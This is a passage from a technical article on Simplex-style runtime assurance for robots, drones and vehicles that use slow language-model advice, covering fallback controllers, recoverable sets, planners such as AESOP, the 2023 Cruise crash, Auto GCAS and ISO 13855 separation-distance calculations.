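| The decision module knows the current state, within a known error | Dirt covers the scanner's window, or scans arrive late |
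| The module and the fallback run in every control period | The computer crashes, or another program takes up the processor |
| The fallback is correct | The braking software contains an error |
| The brakes and motors work as assumed | The brakes are worn, or the floor is wet |
| The surroundings stay within the assumed bounds | A pallet falls just in front of the vehicle |

Desai and colleagues tested their framework on a surveillance drone, in simulation and in real flights. The drone stayed safe even when they introduced faults into its main controller. However, they assumed trustworthy position estimates, no wind, and stationary obstacles that were known in advance. The tests support the claim that the main controller can fail safely under these assumptions, but they don't show what happens when one of them is false.

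Abdi and colleagues focus on the second premise. In their design, the fallback runs first in each period and writes its command to the motors' buffer. The main controller runs next, and the decision module runs last and replaces the fallback's command only if the main controller's command is safe. If the main controller is late or has crashed, the fallback's safe command is already in the buffer. This order suits a slow language model because the vehicle doesn't have to detect that the model has failed.

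They also add a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the whole computer if the fallback doesn't finish on time. The restart has to be quick enough for the fallback to run again before its deadline. That is realistic for a small embedded controller, but probably not for a computer that runs a large model, which is a good reason to run the fallback and the model on separate computers.

For the first premise, Hobbs and colleagues describe an additional monitor that looks for failed or stale sensor signals. The right response to such a signal depends on the machine. An aircraft's automatic recovery must not start when its navigation is faulty, because it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The warehouse vehicle can brake without knowing where it is, so it should stop when a scan is missing.

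### How much of a plant model remains

The recoverable set requires a plant model, although the main controller and the language model inside it do not. For a vehicle that can stop, the plant model can be very small, consisting of a guaranteed braking rate, the longest time the brakes take to respond, and a bound on how far the vehicle and its surroundings can move in the meantime.

The recoverable set needs only limits that the plant never exceeds, which is much less than the close match between model and plant that a Smith predictor requires. For example, if the brakes are better than assumed, the vehicle stops a little early.

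The guarantee does not hold if the brakes are worse than assumed. Suppose a wet floor reduces the braking rate from 2 to 1 m/s². If the fallback takes over 1.2 m from the wall, the vehicle hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. The correct switching threshold for this braking rate is 2.3 m. Engineers therefore have to measure braking with the heaviest load and on the most slippery floor allowed for the vehicle.

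For more complicated machines, a formula for the stopping distance isn't enough. Engineers have three main ways to find the recoverable set.

| Method | Work in each control period | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Offline analysis | Check whether the state lies inside a region calculated in advance | The region often leaves out many recoverable states |
| Online reachability | Compute every state the plant could reach from here | The computation may not finish in time |
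| Black-box Simplex | Check a proposed sequence of commands and keep the last safe one | It needs sequences that stay safe forever |

The stopping-distance formula is an example of offline analysis. For plants with more variables, engineers often approximate the recoverable set with a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, to make the check fast. The approximation must lie inside the true set, so the fallback takes over earlier than necessary.

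Online reachability avoids some of this caution because it considers only the present situation. The model racing car in *An Empirical Analysis* first computed a region that was larger than necessary, then repeatedly halved the time step to make it more precise. Each refinement took about twice as long as the one before, so the software stopped when it estimated that the next would not finish in time. The car ran on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee timing, and the researchers accepted an occasional missed deadline. On a vehicle near people, a missed deadline should count as a failed check.

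*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), combines the two methods. The researchers do the computationally demanding calculations in advance, for many ranges of operating conditions, and the robot assembles the region that fits its current conditions. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than 10% of the control period.

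The third method allows even the fallback to be unverified. In Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues' *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's next command. The decision module uses a model of the plant to check whether the sequence is safe. If it is, the module stores the sequence and carries out the first command. If it isn't, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

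For the warehouse vehicle, a sequence could be "drive at 2 m/s for one period, then brake to a stop and keep the brakes on". Before driving for another period, the vehicle needs a new sequence that passes the check. If none arrives, it finishes the old one by braking to a stop. The computer can therefore be late without putting the vehicle at risk, provided the vehicle starts with a safe sequence.

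Mehmood and colleagues applied black-box Simplex to groups of simulated F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks. When 15 aircraft had to cross a circle, the networks alone caused a collision, but with black-box Simplex the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

The method still depends on bounds for what the surroundings might do and on a plant model, which the module uses to predict where each sequence leads.

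### Returning control to the main controller

After the fallback has slowed the vehicle, its stopping distance is shorter and the main controller may again satisfy the switching condition. If the module returned control immediately, the main controller could speed up and trigger the fallback again. The two controllers could then alternate up to 20 times a second. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such rapid switching can wear out the motors and make the ride unpleasant. It can also make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

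One solution is to make the condition for returning to the main controller stricter than the condition for leaving it. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) calculate the most the safety margin can shrink in one control period. The fallback takes over when the margin is smaller than this amount. The main controller returns only when the margin is more than *m* times this amount, so it can then run for about *m* periods before another switch. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's margin can shrink by at most 0.2 metres per period and *m* is 10. The main controller then returns only when the margin is more than 2 metres, and it can run for about half a second before another switch.

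Another solution is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback stays in control. The model racing car waited until the main controller had proposed safe commands for 30 periods in a row, or 1.5 seconds. In Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues' *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a delivery robot returns control to the main controller only after the dwell time has passed and only if that controller's next command would keep the robot in the safe region. The second condition is needed because the obstacle may still be there when the dwell time ends. The dwell time must apply only to the return to the main controller, since the vehicle should always be able to switch to the fallback immediately.

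A strict return condition can leave a vehicle stuck. If the warehouse vehicle's fallback can only brake, then after stopping 5 cm from a wall it will never have the 2 m to spare that the condition requires. Desai and colleagues therefore require a fallback that eventually brings the machine back to a state where the main controller can take over. This requirement keeps the vehicle useful, though their safety proof doesn't depend on it. The designer could let the fallback back away slowly after checking behind the vehicle, or allow the main controller to make only movements that lead away from the wall.

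Returning control from the fallback is harder with a slow language model because its answers may be out of date when they arrive. Suppose a pallet falls into the aisle and the fallback takes over. Three seconds later, the model reports that the aisle is clear, based on an image taken 2 seconds before the pallet fell. If the vehicle has just completed a 1.5-second dwell time, it might accept this answer and try to set off again. The decision module would stop it again, but this could repeat with every old answer that has yet to arrive.

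The software should therefore record the time of the switch and discard any permission based on an image taken before it. An image taken just after the switch gives the vehicle usable advice 5 seconds later. If only one request can run at a time, the vehicle first has to wait for the old answer, so the first usable answer takes effect 8 seconds after the switch. Prohibitions from before the switch stay in force, as usual.

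### Fallbacks that do harm

The simplest fallback is to repeat the last command, but this is rarely safe. Mehmood and colleagues' black-box design accepts a command sequence only if the machine would stay safe while repeating the final command forever. "Keep the brakes on" meets this condition for a vehicle standing in a quiet aisle, but "drive at 2 m/s" fails it in any aisle that ends in a wall.

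Stopping can do harm too. A warehouse vehicle that stops in front of a fire exit blocks people's escape, and a forklift may run into one that stops suddenly. On public roads, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes how Cruise's driverless taxis had become stranded in traffic and obstructed emergency crews before October 2023.

Pulling over can make a collision worse, even though it gets the car out of the way. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian and stopped. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), it then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet (6 m) and reaching 7 mph (11 km/h). The department found that this manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further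 injury". It suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company had not told it about the attempt to pull over.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software's response depended on the type of collision. It wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 units of the software, and Cruise wrote that its update would have kept the car stationary. A fuller version, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal such a rare fault.

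Simplex assumes an accurate estimate of the current state, and the car's estimate was wrong. A wide-angle camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them as a person. According to Koopman, the car stopped because a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

In Koopman's timeline, the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, one control period of the warehouse vehicle. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, and suggests that criticism of the earlier strandings may have encouraged a design that moved so soon.

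Carmakers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that such a manoeuvre aims to reach. Koopman points out that the official definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimises it. A roadside stop that is sensible after an engine fault may be wrong after a collision.

Designers should therefore treat stopping and moving again as separate decisions. The warehouse vehicle can brake on very little evidence, but after a possible collision it should stay still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it. Its scanner can't detect anything under the chassis, and the language model's last image was taken before the impact.

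### Machines that can't stop

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter jets, where the main controller is usually the pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. When that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

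Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, advice based on 5-second-old data would have assumed an altitude more than 4,000 feet too high.

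The system's requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions only third. For example, the recovery must not start during landing or refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch the system off. This order reflects how easily pilots might lose trust in the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

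The designers therefore had to find out how late the recovery could start. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt they could wait no longer. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A slow language model with a 5-second delay could not make this decision, because the delay is more than three times as long as that window.

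The manoeuvre ends as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and a pilot or another controller then has to fly it. An aircraft without a pilot needs a fallback that lasts longer. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in airspace known to be free, which lets the aircraft wait safely, as a ground vehicle does when parked with its brakes on. Circling could give a remote operator or a slow language model many minutes to answer, but the aircraft has to leave the circle while it still has enough fuel to reach a runway.

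## Keeping safe options open while the language model reasons

An aircraft circling in free airspace can wait for a slow answer because it will still be able to carry it out. A ground vehicle can often do the same without stopping, by driving so that it could still follow any answer the language model might give. The vehicle then doesn't have to predict the answer, but the designer has to know in advance which answers are possible, and the vehicle usually has to slow down.

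### The price of waiting

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's camera captures a wet patch 9 m ahead. The scanner can't detect it, and only the language model can judge whether it is water or solvent. The possible answers are "continue" and "stop before the patch". Continuing is always possible, so the vehicle only has to make sure that it can still stop. If it begins to brake T seconds after the image, it covers v·T metres while waiting and v²/4 metres while braking at 2 m/s². It stops in time if

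v·T + v²/4 ≤ 9,

which gives a highest speed of

v = 2 · (√(T² + 9) − T).

For any T up to 4 seconds, the vehicle can keep driving at 2 m/s. The table shows what happens with longer delays.

| T | Where such a delay could come from | Highest speed | Time to drive 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | The vehicle's usual delay | 1.66 m/s | 30 s |
| 10 s | The patch comes into view just after an image, with one request at a time | 0.88 m/s | 57 s |
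| 22 s | Claude Fable 5.1's median response in DrivingBench | 0.41 m/s | 2 min |
| 111 s | The slowest 1% of GPT-6 Astra's answers in the robot-arm tests | 0.08 m/s | 10 min |

The vehicle must drive more slowly when the delay is longer. At long delays, the braking distance hardly matters and the highest speed is close to 9/T, so doubling the delay roughly halves the speed. In Qiu and Schotten's highway simulations, the car also drove more slowly the longer it used each forecast.

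Without any other warning, the vehicle would have to drive this slowly all the time in case a patch appeared. With a quick alarm for unusual scenes, it could drive at 2 m/s until one appeared. If the alarm starts the brakes 0.3 seconds after the image, the vehicle has travelled 0.6 m by then, and it can still stop in time if it slows to 1.64 m/s while the language model takes 5 seconds to answer. For a 22-second answer, it would have to slow to 0.35 m/s.

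Keeping each additional option open can require the vehicle to drive more slowly. If the model might also output "turn into the side aisle", and that aisle is 6 m ahead, the vehicle must not pass it before the output arrives. If the model takes 5 seconds, this limits the average speed to 1.2 m/s, even though stopping before the patch would allow 1.66 m/s.

### AESOP: an alarm, a slow model and a planner

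*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method called AESOP. It combines a fast alarm, a slow language model that chooses among recovery options, and a planner that keeps those options available while the model chooses.

The alarm uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before the robot starts work, the software embeds descriptions of scenes in which the robot has operated safely. During operation, it embeds a description of the current scene and compares the result, e, with the stored embeddings eᵢ. The simplest anomaly score is

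s = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The score is therefore −1 for a scene that matches a stored one exactly, and it rises as the scene becomes less familiar. In most of their tests, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes scored below it when each was compared with the others. About one ordinary scene in twenty would then raise a false alarm, which normally only delays the robot.

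An unfamiliar scene may be harmless, so the alarm sends a description of it to the slow model. The model outputs 0 if the robot can continue. Otherwise, it outputs the number of a recovery option, such as landing in a particular field. Each option has a recovery region, a set of states that the designer considers safe and where the robot can stay indefinitely.

The planner uses model predictive control, which plans a sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again from the new state. AESOP's planner computes a normal plan (i = 0) and one recovery plan for each option it is keeping open. All of them look N steps ahead, and the slow model's answer may take up to K steps, with K smaller than N. The planner minimises C(x⁰, u⁰), the cost of the normal plan, under these conditions:

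| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xⁱ(k+1) = f(xⁱ(k), uⁱ(k)) | Every plan obeys the robot's equations of motion, f, starting from its present state |
| xⁱ(k) ∈ X, uⁱ(k) ∈ U | Every plan stays within the limits on states and commands |
| xⁱ(N+1) ∈ Rᵢ for i ≥ 1 | Each recovery plan ends in its own recovery region |
| uⁱ(0) = u⁰(0) | All plans begin with the same command |
| uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for the first K steps, i, j ≥ 1 | The recovery plans are identical until the answer is due |

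The last condition is there because the robot doesn't yet know which recovery plan it will need. It can follow the shared part while it waits and switch to the right branch when the answer arrives. After an alarm, the software stops changing the set of options and solves the problem again at every step, reducing K and N by one each time. In simulation, this made a drone descend and slow down while the model was reasoning, although nobody had programmed it to.

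The shared first part can also be useful without a language model. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes a car that follows one plan suited to several predictions of what other traffic will do, and commits to one of them later. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), changing the length of the shared part from 3 to 20 steps had no consistent effect on safety violations or driving time, but longer shared parts took more time to compute. At 20 steps a second, the warehouse vehicle would need 100 shared steps to cover a 5-second wait for an answer. That is well outside the tested range, so the result may not hold for it.

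### What the guarantee covers

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, the robot never breaks its limits and always has at least one recovery option. If the slow model chooses one of the options open at the time of the alarm, the robot reaches the region for that option within N + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

The proof assumes that the answer arrives within K steps and that the equation f describes the robot's motion exactly. It also treats the limits and recovery regions as fixed, so it doesn't cover a person who walks into the landing field after the alarm. It shows only that the robot can carry out the answer, so the theorem still holds if a drone lands in a field the model should have rejected.

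In a test, a real drone jumped upwards just before landing on a box because its planner used an inexact equation that ignored the cushion of air that builds up under a drone near a surface. The position-tracking system also had a blind spot there. The drone still landed, but the jump could have been serious if the landing area had been smaller.

The warehouse vehicle can keep a stop available with only a guaranteed braking rate and a limit on its speed, rather than an exact f. The same two bounds were enough for the recoverable set of its fallback controller. Keeping a turn into a side aisle available requires a better model, which must also include how tightly the vehicle can turn at each speed.

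### Tests on drones and in a driving simulator

The clearest test of the planner used 500 simulated drone flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment. The planner looked 4 seconds ahead and allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer. With AESOP, the drone always reached the landing region that the model chose. A planner that kept recovery plans ready but didn't allow for the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that made no recovery plan until the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. Having recovery plans ready therefore helped little unless they remained possible until the answer arrived.

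The perfect score follows from the theorem because the researchers assumed that every answer would arrive within the 1.5 seconds. In practice, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds when each wrote out its reasoning. The real drone's planner planned only 10 seconds ahead, so GPT-4 would usually have answered after the plan ended. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it judged only 77% of unusual scenes correctly in a separate text-based test, compared with 90% for GPT-4.

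The real drone was meant to land on a red box, but it could land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone instead. When another drone was already on the red box, the real drone pulled back, waited and then landed on the blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it went to the holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the alarm, but the model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

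The driving experiments tested only the alarm, using images from the simulator CARLA. The anomalies were a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. An alarm based on embeddings from Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, caught 95% of them with 5% false alarms, and did better than GPT-4. However, this result used corrected scene descriptions. With the object detector's own descriptions, accuracy was at best 70%, partly because the detector was not trained on simulated images.

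False alarms also became more common in unfamiliar places. When the researchers removed the routes with anomalies from the stored scenes, Mistral's false alarm rate rose to 19%, while the rate for CLIP, a model that embeds the image directly, rose from 5% to 57%. A warehouse vehicle with such an alarm might slow down repeatedly after somebody rearranged the racks.

These language models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The planner doesn't depend on a particular model, so a better one can replace GPT-3.5 Turbo if its answers arrive within K steps.

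### When the answer misses its deadline

For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 test queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95% of them. About one answer in twenty could therefore arrive late, although none did during the flights. The theorem doesn't cover late answers, and the researchers left open whether software could choose a fallback automatically when time runs out.

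For the warehouse vehicle, the designer can make that choice in advance. If the vehicle approaches the wet patch at 1.66 m/s, it is 0.69 m from the edge after 5 seconds, which is exactly its braking distance. If the model still hasn't answered, the fast loop brakes. K is then the time the vehicle waits before taking the safest option by itself, so K no longer has to be an upper limit on the model's latency. If "continue" arrives 3 seconds late, the vehicle can set off again once the fast loop has checked the conditions attached to that permission.

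This works only if the default remains safe for as long as the model might take to answer. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar scheme to a small autonomous vessel in a harbour. After an alarm, software marks up to 15 short paths across open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model chooses one or tells the vessel to hold its position. If the model doesn't answer in time, or gives an invalid answer, the vessel holds its position and alerts a human operator, who can take control at any moment.

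The researchers asked at least 11 people to judge the options in each of 40 harbour scenes, which included divers' flags, people in the water and fires. A majority accepted holding position in only 45% of the scenes. The best model, GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, chose an acceptable option in 68%. The uncertainty ranges overlap (31–60% and 52–80%) because there were so few scenes, but the result still suggests that a default can often be wrong when the hazard is a nearby fire or a person who needs help.

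The same study suggests that waiting longer may improve scene understanding only a little. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 out of 1 for understanding the scenes and took 5.7 seconds, while GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. The difference in scores was within the margin of error. If newer models behave similarly, a designer should choose a short K and a fast model, because the warehouse vehicle loses most of its speed with the longer wait.

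Christensen and colleagues also ran the full sequence five times on the real vessel. The model took about 30 seconds to answer, and the vessel then followed the chosen path at 1 knot (about 0.5 m/s) until the operator took over. The researchers raised the alarm by hand, so these runs tested the handover but not hazard detection.

### Doing the slow reasoning beforehand

Another way to reduce the wait is to query the model before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called FORTRESS. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing places in the drone's camera images, which takes 5.8 seconds per query. A language model also lists what could go wrong in that environment, such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds.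 The software stores both results.

After an alarm, the drone can act without waiting for either model. It uses embeddings to compare descriptions of nearby places with the stored dangers, then plans a landing route that avoids the unsafe places. The comparison takes 0.011 seconds and the planning takes 1.28 seconds. If the warehouse vehicle could respond to the wet patch that quickly, it could keep driving at 2 m/s, since any response within 4 seconds leaves it room to stop.

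Stored landing places can become outdated. A flat roof that was empty a minute ago may now have people on it, and the drone avoids them only if its object detector recognises them. The quick comparison also depends heavily on the embedding model. One model classified 97% of test scenes correctly for a boat, averaged over safe and unsafe scenes, but only 73% for a real four-legged robot in a room under construction. Another scored 90% for that robot and 72% for the boat. The slower reasoning model o4-mini scored 85% and 76%. A designer would therefore have to test the embeddings at the site where the robot will work.

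Ganai and colleagues assume that landing places don't move and that each danger has a fixed radius. Their method could prepare the warehouse vehicle for a known spill or a closed aisle, but the vehicle would still need the scanner for a moving forklift.

### Advice that may only tighten the limits

So far, the model has chosen among complete manoeuvres. A designer can also let it adjust the limits within which the fast loop drives. The most cautious rule is that advice may tighten these limits but never loosen them beyond fixed values:

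speed limit = min(fixed limit, advised limit),

minimum distance = max(fixed distance, advised distance).

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's fixed speed limit is 2 m/s. If the model recognises a wet-floor sign and advises 1 m/s, the vehicle slows down. If it advises 3 m/s, the limit stays at 2 m/s. A late, wrong or missing answer can therefore never let the vehicle exceed its fixed limits.

Qiu and Schotten's highway system uses a weaker form of this rule. Each forecast has an authority level, which changes how far the scene may depart from the forecast before the software discards the forecast. But no authority level can suspend an abort condition.

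The fixed limits have to be safe without any advice, so they must suit the worst conditions the vehicle may meet. The warehouse vehicle's switching threshold in front of a wall is 1.3 m on a dry floor and 2.3 m on the wet floor considered earlier, so using the larger value everywhere adds only a metre on dry floors. The difference is much larger on a road. At 90 km/h, a car needs at least 40 m to brake on a dry surface with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and at least 159 m on snow with a coefficient of 0.2. A car that always kept the distances required on snow would be hard to use on dry roads.

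### VLM-CASE: a safety envelope that adapts in both directions

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a vision-language model loosen the limits as well as tighten them. Every 2 seconds, the model receives an image from a car's front camera and chooses labels from short lists for the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. The model is an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on 8,448 images, and takes 1.18 seconds to answer. Fixed software converts the labels into a friction coefficient μ (0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet, 0.2 for snow) and a visibility value o between 0 and 1.

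These two numbers determine a safety envelope, the set of commands that the controller may choose from 20 times a second. Braking and steering have to share the available grip:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where a_x is the acceleration along the road, a_y the sideways acceleration in a bend, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The gap to the car ahead must be at least

vρ + ½āρ² + (v + āρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L) + (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α.

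The first four terms are the responsibility-sensitive safety rule described earlier. Here ā is the car's acceleration during the response time ρ, b is its braking rate, and v_L and b_L are the speed and braking rate of the car ahead. On a slippery road, b falls to μg and the required gap grows. The last term adds distance when visibility is poor and is zero when o is 1. The constants d₀, τ and α set its size.

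In the main experiment, run in CARLA, the car ahead braked hard to a stop. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of 18 runs that succeeded. A run failed if the car left its lane or stopped too close to the one ahead.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety envelope | 100 | 50 | 6 |
| Model adjusts driving preferences, no envelope | 100 | 78 | 50 |
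| Envelope fixed for a dry road and clear view | 100 | 94 | 50 |
| VLM-CASE | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On snow with no car ahead, VLM-CASE completed all 18 runs, while the controller with the fixed envelope completed 6. VLM-CASE slowed down before each bend and averaged 44 km/h, while the fixed controller kept its speed and slid out of the lane. When following another car, VLM-CASE increased its average gap from 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit night.

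Adapting to friction explains the large benefit on snow. A version that adapted only to friction also succeeded in every snow run, while one that adapted only to visibility succeeded in half. The evidence for adapting to visibility is weaker, since the difference between 94% and 100% success on the wet road is a single run.

The experiments provide weaker evidence about delay, because each run kept the same surface and weather throughout, so a report could not become outdated. On a real road, the report in use can be up to 3.2 seconds old, and a car at 90 km/h covers 80 m in that time. If the dry road ends in a patch of snow, the snow has to be recognisable in the camera image more than 80 m before the point where the car must have slowed down.

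The guarantee also depends on the label being right. The model named the road surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, which came from the same simulator as its training images. At one report every 2 seconds, a 0.6% error rate would produce about ten wrong reports an hour. If the model mistakes snow for a dry road, the controller will plan for braking up to four times as hard as the road allows, and the envelope does not protect against that mistake.

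Allowing the model only to tighten the limits would not help if the fixed values were set for a dry road and a clear view. If no report of snow arrived, the car would keep the fixed envelope in the table, which failed in half of the runs. A safer compromise would start from the limits for snow and let a report of a dry road loosen them only for a limited time. Reports of snow would remain in force until several newer images contradicted them, so a single wrong label could not loosen the limits.

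### When slowing down does harm

More caution isn't always safer in traffic, because other drivers have to respond, and the rule that advice may only tighten the limits doesn't account for this. Suppose a forklift follows the warehouse vehicle at the same speed, 2 m behind, and its driver copies every change of speed 1.5 seconds late. When the vehicle slows down, the gap shrinks by the reduction in speed multiplied by 1.5 seconds. If the language model takes 5 seconds to answer, the vehicle slows from 2 to 1.66 m/s and the gap shrinks by 0.5 m. If the model takes 22 seconds, the vehicle slows to 0.41 m/s, which would shrink the gap by 2.4 m, so the forklift hits the vehicle.

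Slowing down gradually helps if the driver behind notices the shrinking gap and brakes harder than the vehicle does. The designer can also have the fast loop measure the gap behind and slow the vehicle over a longer time when that gap is short. Slowing over a longer time uses up some of the distance to the patch, so the vehicle may have to stop before the model has answered.

A late order can also slow the vehicle in the wrong place. If "slow to 0.4 m/s" arrives when the vehicle has just entered a junction 4 m wide, its front takes 10 seconds to cross instead of 2, with forklifts approaching from both sides. The order may have been meant for a wet patch on a route the vehicle has since turned off. An order to slow down should therefore specify the stretch of floor it applies to, so that the fast loop can ignore it elsewhere and clear the junction before obeying it.

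## When direct sensing must override the advice

The fast loop can delay an order to slow down until the vehicle has cleared a junction, but it must brake without delay for someone walking towards the vehicle, often before the language model can assess that person. How long it can wait for that assessment depends on the distance between the vehicle and the person and on their speeds.

### The override condition

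Suppose the warehouse vehicle is driving at 2 m/s and a worker is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the usual figure for walking speed in machine safety. Let v be the vehicle's speed, b its braking rate, w the worker's speed, and r the time from the measurement to the start of braking. The vehicle stops r + v/b seconds after the measurement, and the worker may keep walking all that time. The vehicle will be at rest before they meet if the distance between them was at least

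D(r) = v·r + v²/(2b) + w·(r + v/b).

With the scanner, the delay r is 0.1 seconds. The vehicle covers 1.2 m and the worker 1.76 m, so the distance D is about 3 m. With the language model, r is 5 seconds. The vehicle covers 11 m and the worker 9.6 m, so D is 20.6 m. Each extra second of delay adds 3.6 m to D because the vehicle and worker approach each other at 3.6 m/s.

If harm could occur before fresh advice could arrive and take effect, the fast loop must decide without the model. Here, that applies whenever the worker is less than 20.6 m away. The fast loop still doesn't have to brake at 20 m. It can keep driving and measuring until the distance has fallen to about 3 m, and by then the worker may have turned into a side aisle.

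Even the 20.6 m figure holds only if the camera takes an image at the right moment. If the worker steps out just after an image and the vehicle sends one request at a time, r is almost 10 seconds and D is 38.6 m. The scanner has the same problem on a much smaller scale because it measures every 0.05 seconds. The gap can shrink by 0.18 m between scans, so the fast loop should brake when a scan shows less than 3.14 m.

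The table shows what happens if the vehicle drives more slowly.

| Vehicle's speed | Distance needed with the scanner | Distance needed with 5-second-old advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.96 m | 20.6 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.31 m | 14.1 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.67 m | 11.0 m |

Driving at a quarter of the speed cuts the first distance by more than three quarters but the second by less than half. A vehicle that relied on the model to protect people would have to stand still whenever anyone was within 8 m, the distance a worker can walk in 5 seconds.

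### Response time in machine safety rules

Machine builders already use calculations of this kind. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), better known as ISO 13855, covers the placement of safeguards such as light curtains and laser scanners. It defines a separation distance S, the minimum distance between a safeguard and a danger that lets the machine become safe before a person can reach it. A guide from a maker of safety equipment, Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, gives the formula as

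S = K·T + D_DS + Z.

K is the speed at which the person or body part approaches, and T is the overall response time. D_DS is how far a body part can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z covers any further allowances. For hands and arms, K is 2 m/s. If a press takes 0.3 seconds to stop after a hand breaks a light curtain, the curtain must be at least 0.6 m from the press, plus D_DS and Z.

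ISO counts T from the moment the sensor triggers until the danger has been reduced as intended, so T includes the braking time. It also defines a safeguard's response time as a maximum, which typically includes a tolerance for measurement errors and friction. A designer therefore can't use a language model's median response time in the formula, and a shared cloud service has no guaranteed maximum to use instead.

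Unlike a press, the warehouse vehicle also moves towards the person. The 2024 edition adds a calculation for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown. The formula for D(r) simplifies the same idea and leaves out the allowances. For instance, a scanner near the floor detects a worker's shins, but an outstretched arm may be 0.8 m closer to the vehicle. Allowing for the arm would raise the braking threshold from 3.14 m to 3.94 m.

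The standard doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. If someone runs toward the warehouse vehicle at 4 m/s and it starts its emergency stop when they are 3.14 m away, the vehicle will still be moving at about 1.1 m/s when they collide. A designer who expects running, or children, has to use a higher speed in the calculation.

Braking to a complete stop isn't always necessary. ISO defines "speed and separation control" as a safety function that maintains the separation distance by changing the machine's speed or path. ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, has a similar function called speed and separation monitoring. Its protective distance is the sum of the person's movement, the robot's movement while it reacts and brakes, and allowances for measurement errors.

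Under such a rule, the warehouse vehicle could drive at up to 1.36 m/s with a worker 2 m away and up to 0.68 m/s with the worker 1 m away. If the worker kept walking towards it, the vehicle would have to slow down almost as sharply as in an emergency stop. The rule helps when the worker stops or turns away, because the vehicle can then continue slowly.

For cars, the responsibility-sensitive safety rule makes response time even more important, because it assumes that the rear car may accelerate until it responds. Suppose two cars are driving at 50 km/h, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response time. The required gap is 9.6 m for a response time of 0.5 seconds and 126 m, about 13 times as large, for 5 seconds.

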